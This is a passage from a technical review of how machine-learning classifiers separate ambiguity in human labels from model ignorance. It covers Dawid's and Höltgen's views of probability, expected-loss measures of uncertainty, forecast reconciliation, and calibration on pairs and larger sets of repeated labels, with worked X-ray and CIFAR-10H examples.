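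The label also depends on the question asked. A cautious doctor might say yes to "would you order a cast?" and no to "does this bone need one?" Höltgen makes a similar point about rain forecasts, which depend on how much rain counts as rain and where someone measures it. Context can also change how raters' answers split. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters disagreed more when they saw whole paragraphs than single words.

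Dawid gives an example about exams that also applies to labels. If a student called Karl is about to take Statistics, his risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails other exams or the rate at which other students fail Statistics. Each is a reasonable forecast for someone who has only that information, but the two will usually differ. Similarly, a doctor who orders casts for 20% of all patients may be about to read a scan for which 70% of doctors would order one. Neither figure alone is the probability that this doctor will order a cast for this scan. Dawid notes that it is far from obvious how to combine the two, although a mathematically difficult method exists.

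π(x) can have a meaning without being a hidden property of the scan. Suppose a forecaster sees no reason to distinguish one doctor from another, so the probability they give a sequence of yes and no answers depends only on how many there are of each, not on their order. Statisticians call such answers exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that anyone who holds this view of an endless series of answers must expect the share of yes answers to settle at some value. If they learned that value, they would have to treat the answers as independent, each with that probability of being yes. So a forecaster can have a second-order distribution over π without believing that π was fixed in advance. But whether the forecaster can treat the answers as exchangeable depends on what they know, and they no longer can once they learn which doctors are surgeons.

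The share of yes answers can settle at a stable value that did not exist before anyone answered. Dawid shows this with an urn that starts with one red and one green ball. Each ball drawn goes back in with another of the same colour. Doctors in a reading room could follow the earlier answers they hear in the same way, with red for yes and green for no. After s yes answers out of n, the next doctor would say yes with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). Someone who starts from a uniform prior and thinks the scan has a fixed but unknown share would make the same forecast. The two accounts give every sequence of answers the same probability, so nobody could tell them apart from one room's record. In the reading room, though, the share settles at a value produced by chance in the first few answers.

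We could tell them apart with a second room, because it would probably settle at a different value. In the ChaosNLI data, two separate groups of 100 people split in very similar ways, so those splits were probably not accidents of this kind. They are stable facts about a population given a certain task, which is a weaker claim than saying that each sentence has its own true distribution.

*The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) recommends dropping the assumption of a true distribution in social settings, but accepts it as a useful idealisation for very stable systems such as gambling devices. Labelling seems to fall between these cases. The ChaosNLI splits were fairly stable, but what people find offensive may change within a few years.

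### Irreducible for the time being

If the split depends on what the forecaster knows, so does the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, written for engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric if not.

ICLR Blogposts applies this idea to a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. While the chatbot is still asking, its uncertainty about the right answer is reducible. When it stops, any remaining uncertainty becomes irreducible until it asks another question. In the hospital, doubt about a blurry scan is epistemic if the patient can return for another scan and aleatoric if not, although the blurry scan and the classifier are the same in both cases.

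A limited model raises a similar problem. Suppose a classifier can only draw a straight line between two kinds of scan, but the real boundary is curved. It will make some errors however much data it gets. A model that could draw curves could reduce them, so they count as irreducible only if the definition holds the type of model fixed. ICLR Blogposts notes that researchers have used both definitions.

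Not all engineers think the distinction is just a matter of choice. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, maintains that the two kinds of uncertainty come from different sources and differ fundamentally in meaning. Engineers estimate how the wind on a building varies from past records, and more records improve the estimate without reducing the variation. This is a fair description once the engineer has chosen to treat wind as a series of random loads. A meteorologist forecasting tomorrow's gusts has chosen differently, and would treat some of the same variation as something to learn about. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition allows both choices, but it means that a classifier can't discover by itself which part of its uncertainty is irreducible, because someone has to specify what further information is available.

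### Probabilities as the output of a method

Höltgen extends this to every probability, including those for dice. A forecaster chooses what to record about the situation, which Höltgen calls an abstraction, and then chooses a function that turns the record into a number. Casino odds look objective because almost everyone makes the same choices. But in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the standard odds, and used it successfully in casinos.

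Dawid and Höltgen both discuss the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The number probably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation. Dawid asks whether she was right to treat it as her own risk. Höltgen says she was, as long as she understood that the number depended on the method. For the same reason, Höltgen doesn't consider the reference class problem a real problem. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so people should choose one that seems likely to be calibrated on the cases they care about.

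Höltgen uses the choice of whether to carry an umbrella to show why such numbers are useful even when there is no true probability for them to match. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and getting caught in the rain without one causes 3. If the forecast chance of rain is p, the expected annoyance is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it is better whenever p is above 25%.

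Suppose the forecast chance of rain is 50% on 40 days and 10% on another 60, and the walker carries an umbrella only on the first 40. If carrying it needlessly counts as 1 and getting wet counts as 3, the expected total is 40 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.3 = 38. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 20 of the first 40 days and 6 of the other 60. The walker then carries the umbrella needlessly on 20 days and gets wet on 6, for an actual total of 20 + 6 × 3 = 38. The two totals match even if the weather on every day was fixed in advance.

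The X-ray classifier's 50% is therefore not an estimate of anything in the scan. If the classifier is calibrated on a thousand scans, a hospital can use its probabilities to plan for them. They are less useful to a patient with one serious decision to make. Höltgen admits that nobody can count on calibration over so few cases, and that a good record gives only some, perhaps small, reason to trust a single forecast.

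### Uncertainty as expected loss

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, start from a decision. Someone has to choose an action a without knowing some quantity z, and a loss function ℓ(a, z) gives the cost of each action for each value of z. The uncertainty in a belief p is the loss that the believer expects from the best available action:

h(p) = min_a E_p[ℓ(a, z)]

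When the decision is a numerical guess scored by squared error, h is the variance. When it is a stated distribution scored by the logarithmic penalty, h is the entropy. Other decisions lead to other measures. In the table, z is whether a bone needs a cast, and the penalty is 1 for an unnecessary cast and 4 for leaving out a needed one.

| Probability that the bone needs a cast | Expected cost of a cast | Expected cost of no cast | Uncertainty for this decision | Entropy in bits |
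|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.47 |

A doctor facing these costs is most uncertain at 20%, not at 50%. Probabilities of 10% and 90% have the same entropy, but the doctor's expected cost is four times as high at 10% as at 90%.

Uncertainty also depends on what z is. If a model is certain that people split evenly over whether a comment is offensive, it has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next person's label and none about the split. The next table gives the entropy, in bits, of four beliefs about three quantities.

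| Belief about the share who would say "offensive" | Next person's label | The share itself | The majority's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 50% | 1.00 | 0 | No majority |
| Certain of 60% | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Half on 60%, half on 90% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half on 0%, half on 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model in the third row is uncertain about the share but certain of the majority view. Whether it counts as uncertain overall depends on whether a website uses it to apply a majority rule or to predict how many users will complain.

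This also helps with the dispute over the uniform and two-point beliefs, because each side's intuition is right for a different task. Suppose there are eleven possible shares, 0, 0.1, ..., 1. If the task is to assign probabilities to the shares, the uniform belief is more uncertain because it has the higher entropy. If the task is to guess the share with a squared-error loss, the two-point belief is more uncertain, because the best guess has an expected loss of 0.25 under it and 0.10 under the uniform belief.

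### What more data would remove

Bickford Smith and colleagues keep a distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, but they define it by what would happen if the model received more data. The irreducible part is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after an endless supply of new data. The reducible part is the rest:

reducible = h(current belief) − average of h(belief after endless new data)

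The result depends on the loss function, how the model learns and how people gather the data. Suppose a learner gives a scan a 50% chance of being labelled "cast", although every doctor would say yes. The learner can recognise a scan it has seen before, but otherwise can't tell this one from its lookalikes, half of which would get a unanimous no. If the hospital collects one label for each of a million new lookalikes, the forecast for this scan will stay at 50%, so the full one bit of uncertainty is irreducible. If the hospital instead asks more and more doctors about this scan, the forecast will approach 100%, so the full bit is reducible.

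This division depends more on a true distribution than the definition of uncertainty does. A model's expected loss comes from its own beliefs, but the formula averages over the data that the world would really supply, which Bickford Smith and colleagues describe as coming from a generating process. A sceptic about such processes could drop the average and ask how much the data that actually arrive reduce the uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues advise putting less weight on the infinite-data division, because nobody has infinite data, and consider it more useful to estimate the effect of a limited amount of new data.

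They also explain why the usual entropy split can be a bad estimate of this division. Mutual information, the "epistemic" part of the split, is the reduction in uncertainty calculated from the model's own predictions of future data. When the model has seen little data, those predictions are poor, so the calculated reduction can be far from the real one. One of their tests used a fair coin and a model that learned the coin's bias from tosses. The table shows a similar case in which doctors split evenly on a scan and the model starts with a uniform prior over their split. With unlimited data, the model would predict 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit.

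| Answers so far | Forecast of "cast" | Entropy now | Reduction the model expects | Real long-run reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 yes | 67% | 0.92 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| 5 yes, 5 no | 50% | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 50 yes, 50 no | 50% | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0 |

After one yes, the model's expected reduction in uncertainty from more data is 0.20 bits, but its uncertainty will actually rise by 0.08 bits. If every doctor would say yes, the expected reduction is instead too small. It is again 0.28 bits at the start, but the actual reduction is 1 bit.

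Despite this, mutual information works well for choosing which inputs to label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that it did this better than total entropy, even in experiments where total entropy estimated the long-run reduction more accurately. They suggest that it succeeds because it tracks something more immediate, which is how much the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters. In their coin test and a similar test with continuous data, mutual information estimated this more accurately than it estimated the long-run reduction.

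### Making two models settle their differences

If no true probability exists, two hospitals whose classifiers give the same scan 90% and 30% may seem to have nothing to argue about. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that they do, as long as the classifiers disagree often enough and the hospitals accept the same data. The procedure needs fresh cases that neither model trained on, with one recorded outcome each:

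1. Find all the cases on which the two forecasts differ by more than a chosen margin, such as 10 percentage points. Stop if these make up less than a chosen fraction of all cases.
2. Separate the cases on which the first model is higher from those on which the second is higher.
3. In each set, compare each model's average forecast with the real frequency. Pick the model and set with the worst mismatch, giving more weight to larger sets.
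4. Shift that model's forecasts for the whole set so that their average is (almost exactly) the real frequency. Then go back to step 1.

At least one model must fail the test in step 3. If one model is always more than 10 points higher on a set, the two averages differ by more than 10 points, so the real frequency is more than 5 points from at least one of them. Each correction lowers the model's average squared error by the square of the shift times the fraction of all cases that are in the set. The error can't fall below zero, so the corrections have to end, and they end only when the models agree on nearly all cases.

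Of the two calibrated forecasters compared earlier, the program gives every scan 30%, while the classifier gives a quarter of the scans 90% and the rest 10%. The real frequency in that quarter is 90%, so the procedure raises the program's forecasts there by 60 points. This cuts its squared error by 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.09, from 0.21 to 0.12. Lowering its other forecasts by 20 points cuts the error by another 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.03. The program now gives the same forecasts as the classifier and has the same error of 0.09.

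The argument also applies to the intensive-care models. They differed by more than 20 points on about 2,240 patients, so one model must have given the higher risk for at least 1,120 of them. The real death rate in that group was therefore more than 10 points away from at least one model's average. That model was measurably wrong about a large group of patients and could have been corrected, even if both models looked equally good overall. Stern, by contrast, treats such disagreement as unavoidable between valid models. Roth and colleagues say that equally accurate models can remain in conflict only when developers insist on a particular type of model, because the corrected version may not be of that type.

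The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much information they use about each person. Roth and colleagues say the guarantee would be the same if that information included the position of every molecule in the person's body. The method therefore avoids one part of the reference class problem, since nobody has to choose a short list of features before the comparison starts.

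However, the procedure makes classifiers agree without guaranteeing that they are right. Roth and colleagues imagine a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart from weather records. The same is true of scans with one label each. If two classifiers both give 50% to scans on which doctors are unanimous, there is no disagreement to test, and the procedure stops immediately. The corrections bring a model closer to the truth on average, but they can end while the model is still far from it.

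The guarantee also doesn't cover every individual. Two models might agree to within one point on 99% of people and still disagree about Kasey. Roth and colleagues suggest sending the few remaining cases to a panel of experts or using whichever forecast is better for the person, but they don't claim to know Kasey's true probability.

For labels, the most important condition may be that both sides accept the same data. If one developer collects labels from surgeons and another from emergency doctors, each can be right about their own population. The procedure can then show that their models' predictions differ, but it can't determine which doctors' labels should count.

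Roth and colleagues' result rules out a conclusion that someone might draw from Dawid and Höltgen, that any two calibrated forecasts for a scan are equally good because neither can be true. It doesn't refute Dawid or Höltgen themselves, who both think people should test forecasts against outcomes.

### What "the model does not know" can still mean

Without a true π(x), "the model does not know" can still mean that some available information would reduce the model's expected loss, although it can't mean that the model's probability differs from the scan's real probability. The phrase then refers to a particular decision and a particular source of information, such as a second picture or another doctor's opinion.

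It can also mean that another forecaster, given the same scan and the same question, would do better. Suppose a classifier gives 50% to each of a thousand scans on which doctors are unanimous. Any one of those doctors could look at each scan and correctly predict what a colleague would say, and that record would prove that the classifier lacks knowledge someone else can get from the same scans. If doctors split evenly on every scan, nobody who has only the scans can expect to match that record.

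A model's expected loss describes its own uncertainty, which can differ from its ignorance relative to a better predictor. For example, a model that assigns probability 1 to an even split between labels has no uncertainty left about the split, but a doctor may still predict the label of every scan better than the model does.

Comparing the model with other forecasters can't prove that the scans are ambiguous, though. A better forecaster proves that the model was missing something, but if none does better, the reason may be that nobody has yet noticed the feature that separates the scans.

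## What several labels for the same input can reveal

With only one label per scan, scans that divide doctors evenly produce the same pattern of labels as clear scans that the classifier can't tell apart. A second doctor's label for each scan distinguishes the two cases. Ahdritz and colleagues work through the X-ray case, writing 1 for "cast" and 0 for "no cast". Suppose a hospital takes all the scans that get a 50% prediction and asks two doctors, separately, about each. If doctors split evenly on every scan, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 turn up equally often, but if they are unanimous on every scan, only 00 and 11 turn up. The table adds a group that falls between these two.

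| Share of doctors who would say "cast" | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every scan | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.2 on half the scans, 0.8 on the rest | 34% | 16% | 16% | 34% | 68% |
| 0 on half the scans, 1 on the rest | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The hospital doesn't need many scans to tell the extreme cases apart. If doctors split evenly on every scan, the chance that ten pairs in a row would agree is 1 in 1,024. With 100 scans, agreement of 68% is more than three standard errors above the 50% expected from even splits. Careless answers add some disagreement. If each doctor slipped on 8% of clear scans, the ChaosNLI workers' error rate on clear items, about 15% of the pairs would disagree even though every scan was clear.

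The pairs also give a number for the spread. If a share π of doctors would say "cast", two independent doctors both say it with probability π². Over a group of scans, the average of π² equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

variance of π = (fraction of pairs that are 11) − (fraction of labels that are 1)²

For the middle group, this gives 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09.

### Training a model on pairs

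Johnson and colleagues turned this idea into a way of training classifiers. They compare the model to a student in an exam. A student who doesn't know the answer can improve a guess by looking at a neighbour's paper, while an expert gains nothing from it. So they let the model use one person's label when it predicts another's, and measure how far the prediction moves. They call this cheating. In their image classifiers, it works like this:

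1. For each training image, draw two labels at random from different people.
2. Have the network output a probability for every possible pair of labels, which takes a 2 × 2 table for "cast" and "no cast" and a 10 × 10 table for ten labels.
3. Train it with the usual logarithmic penalty on the probability it gave to the observed pair.
4. For a new image, add up a row of the table to get p(y | x), the probability that one person says y. Divide the table's entry for the pair (y, y) by that sum to get p(y | y, x), the probability that a second person says y if the first did.

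A new image needs no human label, because the model's own table supplies both numbers. The difficulty that Bengs and colleagues found with single labels doesn't arise either, since the model predicts pairs and the data contain pairs. The estimated variance of the label's true share is

V(y | x) = p(y | x) × [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)]

| Share who would say "cast" | p(cast) | p(cast), given a first "cast" | V |
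|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every scan | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.00 = 0 |
| Half 0.2, half 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 |

This formula rearranges the earlier one for resilience. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the variance now describes how much the scans in a prediction group actually differ, rather than a forecaster's belief, which could be wrong.

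### Second-order calibration

Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if it is calibrated in the ordinary sense and also reports the real variances and covariances of the label shares in each prediction group. (A covariance shows whether images with a high share for one label tend to have a high or a low share for another.)

Their main theorem is that calibration on pairs and second-order calibration are equivalent. The proof is short:

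1. Two people label an image independently, so the pair (j, k) has probability π_j π_k.
2. A calibrated pair model outputs the average of this over the group, E[π_j π_k]. Adding up over k gives E[π_j], so the model is also calibrated in the ordinary sense.
3. Subtracting the product of the averages gives E[π_j π_k] − E[π_j] E[π_k], which is the definition of the covariance.
4. In the other direction, adding the product of the averages to a correct covariance gives back the correct pair probability.

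So any method that improves ordinary calibration can improve second-order calibration too, if developers apply it to pairs.

The weaker requirement in *Can we trust our models?* (2026) shows how much the second label adds. The paper calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that get the same second-order distribution, the frequency of "yes" equals that distribution's mean. Single labels are enough to check this. But a model can pass even if it is certain that the probability of "yes" is 0.5 for scans on which doctors are unanimous, as long as half of those scans would get a "yes". The test checks the mean separately for each spread the model reports, but it doesn't check whether the spread is right.

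A correct variance also limits how far the share of doctors who would say "cast" can be from the forecast for most scans. If a pair-calibrated model forecasts 50% for a group of scans, with a variance of 0.001, then for at least 95% of those scans the share is within √(0.001/0.05), or 14 percentage points, of 50%. With a variance of 0.09, the same formula gives more than 100 points, so it doesn't narrow the range of possible shares.

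No real network is perfectly calibrated on pairs, so Johnson and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't assume perfect calibration. For any forecast q for "cast", the check multiplies the forecast's errors on the two labels, (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q). Because the doctors answer independently, the expected product equals (π − q)², the squared distance between the forecast and the true share. With q at 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the doctors agree and −0.25 when they don't, so it averages 0 over evenly split scans and 0.25 over unanimous ones. The product can be computed without knowing π for any scan. With a held-out set of paired labels, a developer can use these products to widen a two-label classifier's error margins until they are reliable on average over new inputs, whatever the true distributions are.

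A 2020 proof by Barber shows that one label per input can't be as informative as several. Without assumptions about the data, an interval computed from single labels that covers the true share of positive labels 95% of the time must also cover the label itself 95% of the time. Each label is 0 or 1, so the interval for an ambiguous scan has to include 0 or 1, and often both, and can't be a narrow band around 50%.

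### The test on photographs

Johnson and colleagues tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, where about 50 people labelled each photograph. They trained their networks on 50,000 other photographs with three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested them on the remaining 5,000 photographs. One pair model was an ordinary image network, and the other used SNGP, a design meant to make a network's output reflect how far an image is from the training images.

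They compared these with five other estimates of a network's error. One came from an ensemble of eight networks, one from an evidential network, and one from SNGP's built-in variance. The fourth came from Epinet, a small add-on network that takes random numbers as an extra input, so that its predictions vary where it has learned little. The last was a naive rule, p(1 − p), which treats all uncertainty as ignorance, as if people never disagreed. They also trained these methods on two labels per photograph, but as separate examples.

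To score each method, its predictions were sorted into 100 bins by the variance it reported. The average reported variance in each bin was then compared with the actual squared distance between the predictions and the shares of people who chose each label. The second-order calibration error is the average gap between the two. All figures are totals over the ten labels.

| Method | Predicted variance | Real squared error | Second-order calibration error |
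|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 |
| SNGP's own variance | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| Pairs, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

The ensemble, SNGP and Epinet underestimated their errors by a factor of about four to ten. The pair models' estimates were much closer, with little or no loss of accuracy. SNGP predicted 94.9% of the original labels correctly both with and without pairs, and the ordinary network predicted 93.6% correctly with pairs and 93.9% without.

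Two altered versions of the dataset reveal more, because the experimenters knew which kind of uncertainty they had added. In one, they split each label into three, such as dog-1, dog-2 and dog-3, and chose among them at random with fixed odds. This makes the labels less predictable without making the photographs harder to recognise. In the other, they rearranged the pixels in the middle of every photograph in the same way. This loses no information, so people's label shares still apply, but it makes the pictures much harder for a network to learn.

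| Method | Random sublabels: predicted | Random sublabels: real | Scrambled pixels: predicted | Scrambled pixels: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 0.574 | 0.034 | 0.354 | 0.314 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.289 |
| Pairs, SNGP | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.280 | 0.286 |

The naive rule wrongly counted the randomness in the sublabels as ignorance. Scrambling the pixels raised the ensemble's real error more than fivefold but only doubled the disagreement among its networks. The pair model's estimate was about right in both cases. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

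Pair prediction also works when the answers are sentences. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about digits of π, such as "That's an even number". They then divided the model's probability for each statement by its probability for the same statement when it was given that statement as someone else's answer. For a digit the model had learned, this ratio was close to 1. For the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, "That's the number six" had a ratio of 0.29. If the model is calibrated, 1 minus the ratio is an upper limit on the chance that nobody would give that statement. The real rate of false statements was usually a little below this limit. A few malformed sentences had ratios in the thousands, which is impossible for a calibrated model. Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest discarding any answer whose ratio is far above or below 1.

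### From two labels to many

Pairs of labels reveal the mean and variance of the label shares in a group, but groups with the same mean and variance can still differ. Suppose that in group A, the share of doctors who would label a scan "yes" is 0.2 for half the scans and 0.8 for the other half. In group B, the share is 0.5 for 64% of scans, 1 for 18% and 0 for 18%. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09, so they produce the same mix of pairs. They also produce the same mix of triples. With four doctors per scan, the doctors split two against two on 15% of the scans in group A and 24% in group B.

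Ahdritz and colleagues extend second-order calibration to k independent labels for one input, which they call a k-snapshot and record as the share of each label. A model is kth-order calibrated if, for each prediction group, the distribution of shares it predicts matches the actual distribution in people's k-snapshots. This is ordinary calibration when k = 1 and is equivalent to the version for pairs of labels when k = 2. As k grows without limit, it becomes higher-order calibration, where the model's second-order distribution matches the actual distribution of π(x), the true label distribution, over the group.

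If a model is higher-order calibrated, the aleatoric part of its entropy split equals the real average entropy of the label distributions in the group, and the epistemic part equals the average divergence of those distributions from the group's mean. Neither result needs any assumption about how the data arise. Conversely, a model whose aleatoric estimates are right under every concave measure of uncertainty must be higher-order calibrated.

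The number of labels per input is limited in practice, so it matters how quickly the approximation improves as labels are added. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a perfectly kth-order calibrated model is within |Y|/(2√k) of higher-order calibration, where |Y| is the number of possible labels. This distance is the average change needed to turn the predicted label distributions into the real ones, summed over all labels. With two labels and k = 100, the bound is 0.1, or an average of 5 percentage points on the share who would say "cast". Halving the bound takes four times as many labels per scan.

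When each input has only a few labels, chance variation in the observed shares makes ambiguity look like ignorance. If doctors are evenly split between two diagnoses on every scan, the true entropy is 1 bit. But if a hospital asks only two doctors about each scan, the two will agree on half the scans, so the average entropy of the observed shares will be 0.5 bits, or zero if the hospital asks only one doctor.

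Two labels per input are enough to remove this bias for one common measure, Brier entropy. It equals 4π(1 − π), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 for an even split, much like entropy in bits. Two independent doctors disagree with probability 2π(1 − π), so the average Brier entropy of a group is twice the rate at which pairs disagree. That gives 1, 0.64 and 0 for the three groups of scans in the first table. With 1,000 pairs, the disagreement rate is accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points.

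Ordinary entropy isn't a quadratic function of the label probabilities, so pairs of labels don't determine its average. Groups A and B both have a Brier entropy of 0.64, but the average ordinary entropy is 0.72 bits in A and 0.64 bits in B. Ahdritz and colleagues show how to approximate entropy from larger snapshots, but the number of scans their proof requires grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They recommend the Brier version for most practical purposes.

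### Adding repeated labels after training

A developer can train on k-snapshots directly, or leave the classifier as it is and add the repeated labels afterwards. Ahdritz and colleagues did the latter on CIFAR-10H:

1. Train an ordinary image classifier with one label per photograph.
2. Sort photographs into 100 groups by the classifier's top label and its confidence, in ten-point bands.
3. Collect k labels for each photograph in half of the dataset.
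4. Replace each group's single prediction with the list of label shares observed in that group.

A new photograph then gets its group's list. The table shows the average error in the estimated entropy on the other half of the dataset.

| Method | Error in estimated entropy |
|---|---|
| Single-label classifier | 0.501 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.308 |
| Epinet | 0.307 |
| 2 labels per photograph | 0.307 |
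| 5 labels | 0.158 |
| 10 labels | 0.088 |
| 50 labels | 0.026 |

Two labels did no better than an ensemble here, partly because these estimates use the raw shares, which have the bias described above. The errors also seem to give extra weight to the harder groups. The average entropy over all the photographs is only 0.17, so a program that reported no disagreement anywhere would be off by at most that much on average.

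The photographs whose uncertainty was estimated to be mostly epistemic showed objects from odd angles or in close crops, but people identified them easily. Those whose uncertainty was estimated to be mostly aleatoric were largely poor pictures that annotators had labeled differently. One of these showed a cat in someone's arms, which doesn't look ambiguous but had still received conflicting labels.

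On FER+, a set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, each with ten labels for the emotion shown, adding labels after training worked better than training on them. With four labels per face, the error was 0.139 when they were added after training and 0.355 when they were used in training, although the two approaches grouped the faces differently. With one label, the error was 0.615, close to the average entropy of the labels, as expected, since a single label makes every face look unanimous. With ten labels, it fell to 0.041. But the reference in that test was itself the share among ten labels, so this figure doesn't show how close ten people come to a larger population.

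In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using a simulation to generate both short memos, for instance about papers under peer review, and their outcomes. Each memo leaves out part of the information behind the outcome, and they can calculate the exact probability of acceptance given what the memo contains, such as 0.860. They can also calculate the exact distribution of k repeated outcomes for that memo. They can then score the same predictor against both the k-label target and the true distribution, and measure the gap that 1/√k only bounds. The simulation removes the doubt about the reference, but it can't show how people's labels behave.

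### How far the guarantees reach

All these guarantees are averages over a prediction group. Suppose half the scans in a group divide doctors evenly, a quarter get a unanimous yes, and a quarter get a unanimous no. A perfectly calibrated pair model assigns each scan a variance of 0.125 and a Brier entropy of 0.5, which suggests moderate ignorance and moderate ambiguity, even though every scan is either as ambiguous as possible or completely clear. More labels would reveal this mixture, but only a model that can separate the scans would reveal which are which.

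The averages also hold only for inputs like those the developer collected. Johnson and colleagues found that their pair model was overconfident outside the range of its training data, so a hospital that buys a new scanner would need to collect new pairs.

The labellers must be independent, because copying between them can look exactly like ignorance in the model. Suppose that doctors split evenly on every scan, but the second doctor copies the first 36% of the time. Then 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, or 68%, of the pairs agree, the same as if the share of doctors giving a positive label were 0.2 on half the scans and 0.8 on the other half. The model's estimate of the variance in that share would be 0.09, when the true variance is zero.

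The way a hospital assigns its doctors can also inflate the estimated variance, even if no doctor copies another. Suppose every scan in a group is like the earlier one, for which 40% of emergency doctors, 90% of surgeons and 60% of all the doctors would order a cast. If 60% of the scans go to two emergency doctors and the rest go to two surgeons, both doctors order a cast for 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 42% of the scans. The estimated variance is then 0.42 − 0.6² = 0.06, although the scans are all alike. Drawing both doctors at random from the whole staff would bring the estimate back to zero.

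Two labels for the same input are most dependent when one is a copy of the other. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model trained on such pairs recovers only the total uncertainty. For the X-rays, every pair would be 00 or 11, so the variance would be 0.25 whether or not the scans were ambiguous, which is the same value the naive rule, p(1 − p), gives.

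Foglia and colleagues also extend pair prediction to numerical measurements. The covariance between two repeated measurements equals the variance of the true means among inputs that the model can't distinguish. It isn't affected by differences in noise between inputs with the same mean. The researchers note that experimental scientists routinely repeat measurements, and they tested the method on wind-tunnel data.

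In some settings, a second label may not exist. Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient's health outcome happens only once, and they regard this as a limit of the problem that no better method could avoid. But a developer training a small model to imitate a large one can sample as many answers from the large model as the budget allows.

Cost is a less strict limit, but it grows quickly with the number of labels per input. With two possible labels, ten people can produce only 11 different vote counts. With ten possible labels, two people can produce 55 and ten people can produce 92,378. To learn the distribution of these counts to within 0.1 with 95% certainty, the bound in Ahdritz and colleagues requires about 8,000 photographs per group with two labels each, and almost 13 million with ten. That is far too pessimistic, since their own experiment succeeded with 5,000 calibration photographs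 in 100 groups. But they leave open how a developer with a fixed budget should choose between more labels per input and more inputs. Pairs seem a sensible start, because they already give the variance. Users of older datasets such as SNLI and MNLI can form pairs from the existing labels without collecting new ones.

### What this means for the four views

The evidence supports the third view most, which looks for a distribution over distributions. Repeated labels let people check such a second-order distribution, at least for groups of inputs. This addresses a possible objection that the distribution describes only the model's belief and can't be checked. However, most of the methods that people usually use to produce these distributions failed the check on CIFAR-10H.

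Those who want probabilities to match people's labels can also keep π(x) as the target and report V as a second output, which gives them the measure of ignorance that their view lacked.

Pairs of opinions measure only how well the model predicts opinions, so a second opinion doesn't establish the chance of being right about a fact. If the target is the biopsy result, the naive rule is correct, because a perfect biopsy of the same mole would always give the same answer.

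A modified form of the fourth view, which denies that the scan has a true distribution of its own, still holds. Johnson and colleagues say that the input x is whatever information makes the two answers independent. If both doctors read the patient's notes and the model receives only the scan, any agreement that comes from the notes counts as the model's own uncertainty. If neither doctor reads them, that uncertainty counts as ambiguity instead. So the hospital sets the boundary between the two when it chooses which doctors to ask and what to show them, and it can then measure how much there is of each.

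## Whether current methods separate ambiguity from ignorance

Most datasets have one label per input, so most developers can't train or check a model on pairs of labels for the same input. Instead, they train an ensemble, or something that imitates one, and split the entropy of its predictions into an aleatoric part (ambiguity) and an epistemic part (ignorance). If the split works, a scan that doctors disagree about should raise only the aleatoric estimate, and a scan unlike anything in the training data should raise only the epistemic one.

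Early results looked promising. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) compared four methods on a toy numerical problem and on the faces in FER+, which were easier tests than later researchers used, and found that ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best.

### A benchmark on photographs

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so their entropy can be split into aleatoric and epistemic estimates. For each of these twelve, they computed the rank correlation between the two estimates across the photographs. The correlation is 1 if both estimates put the photographs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

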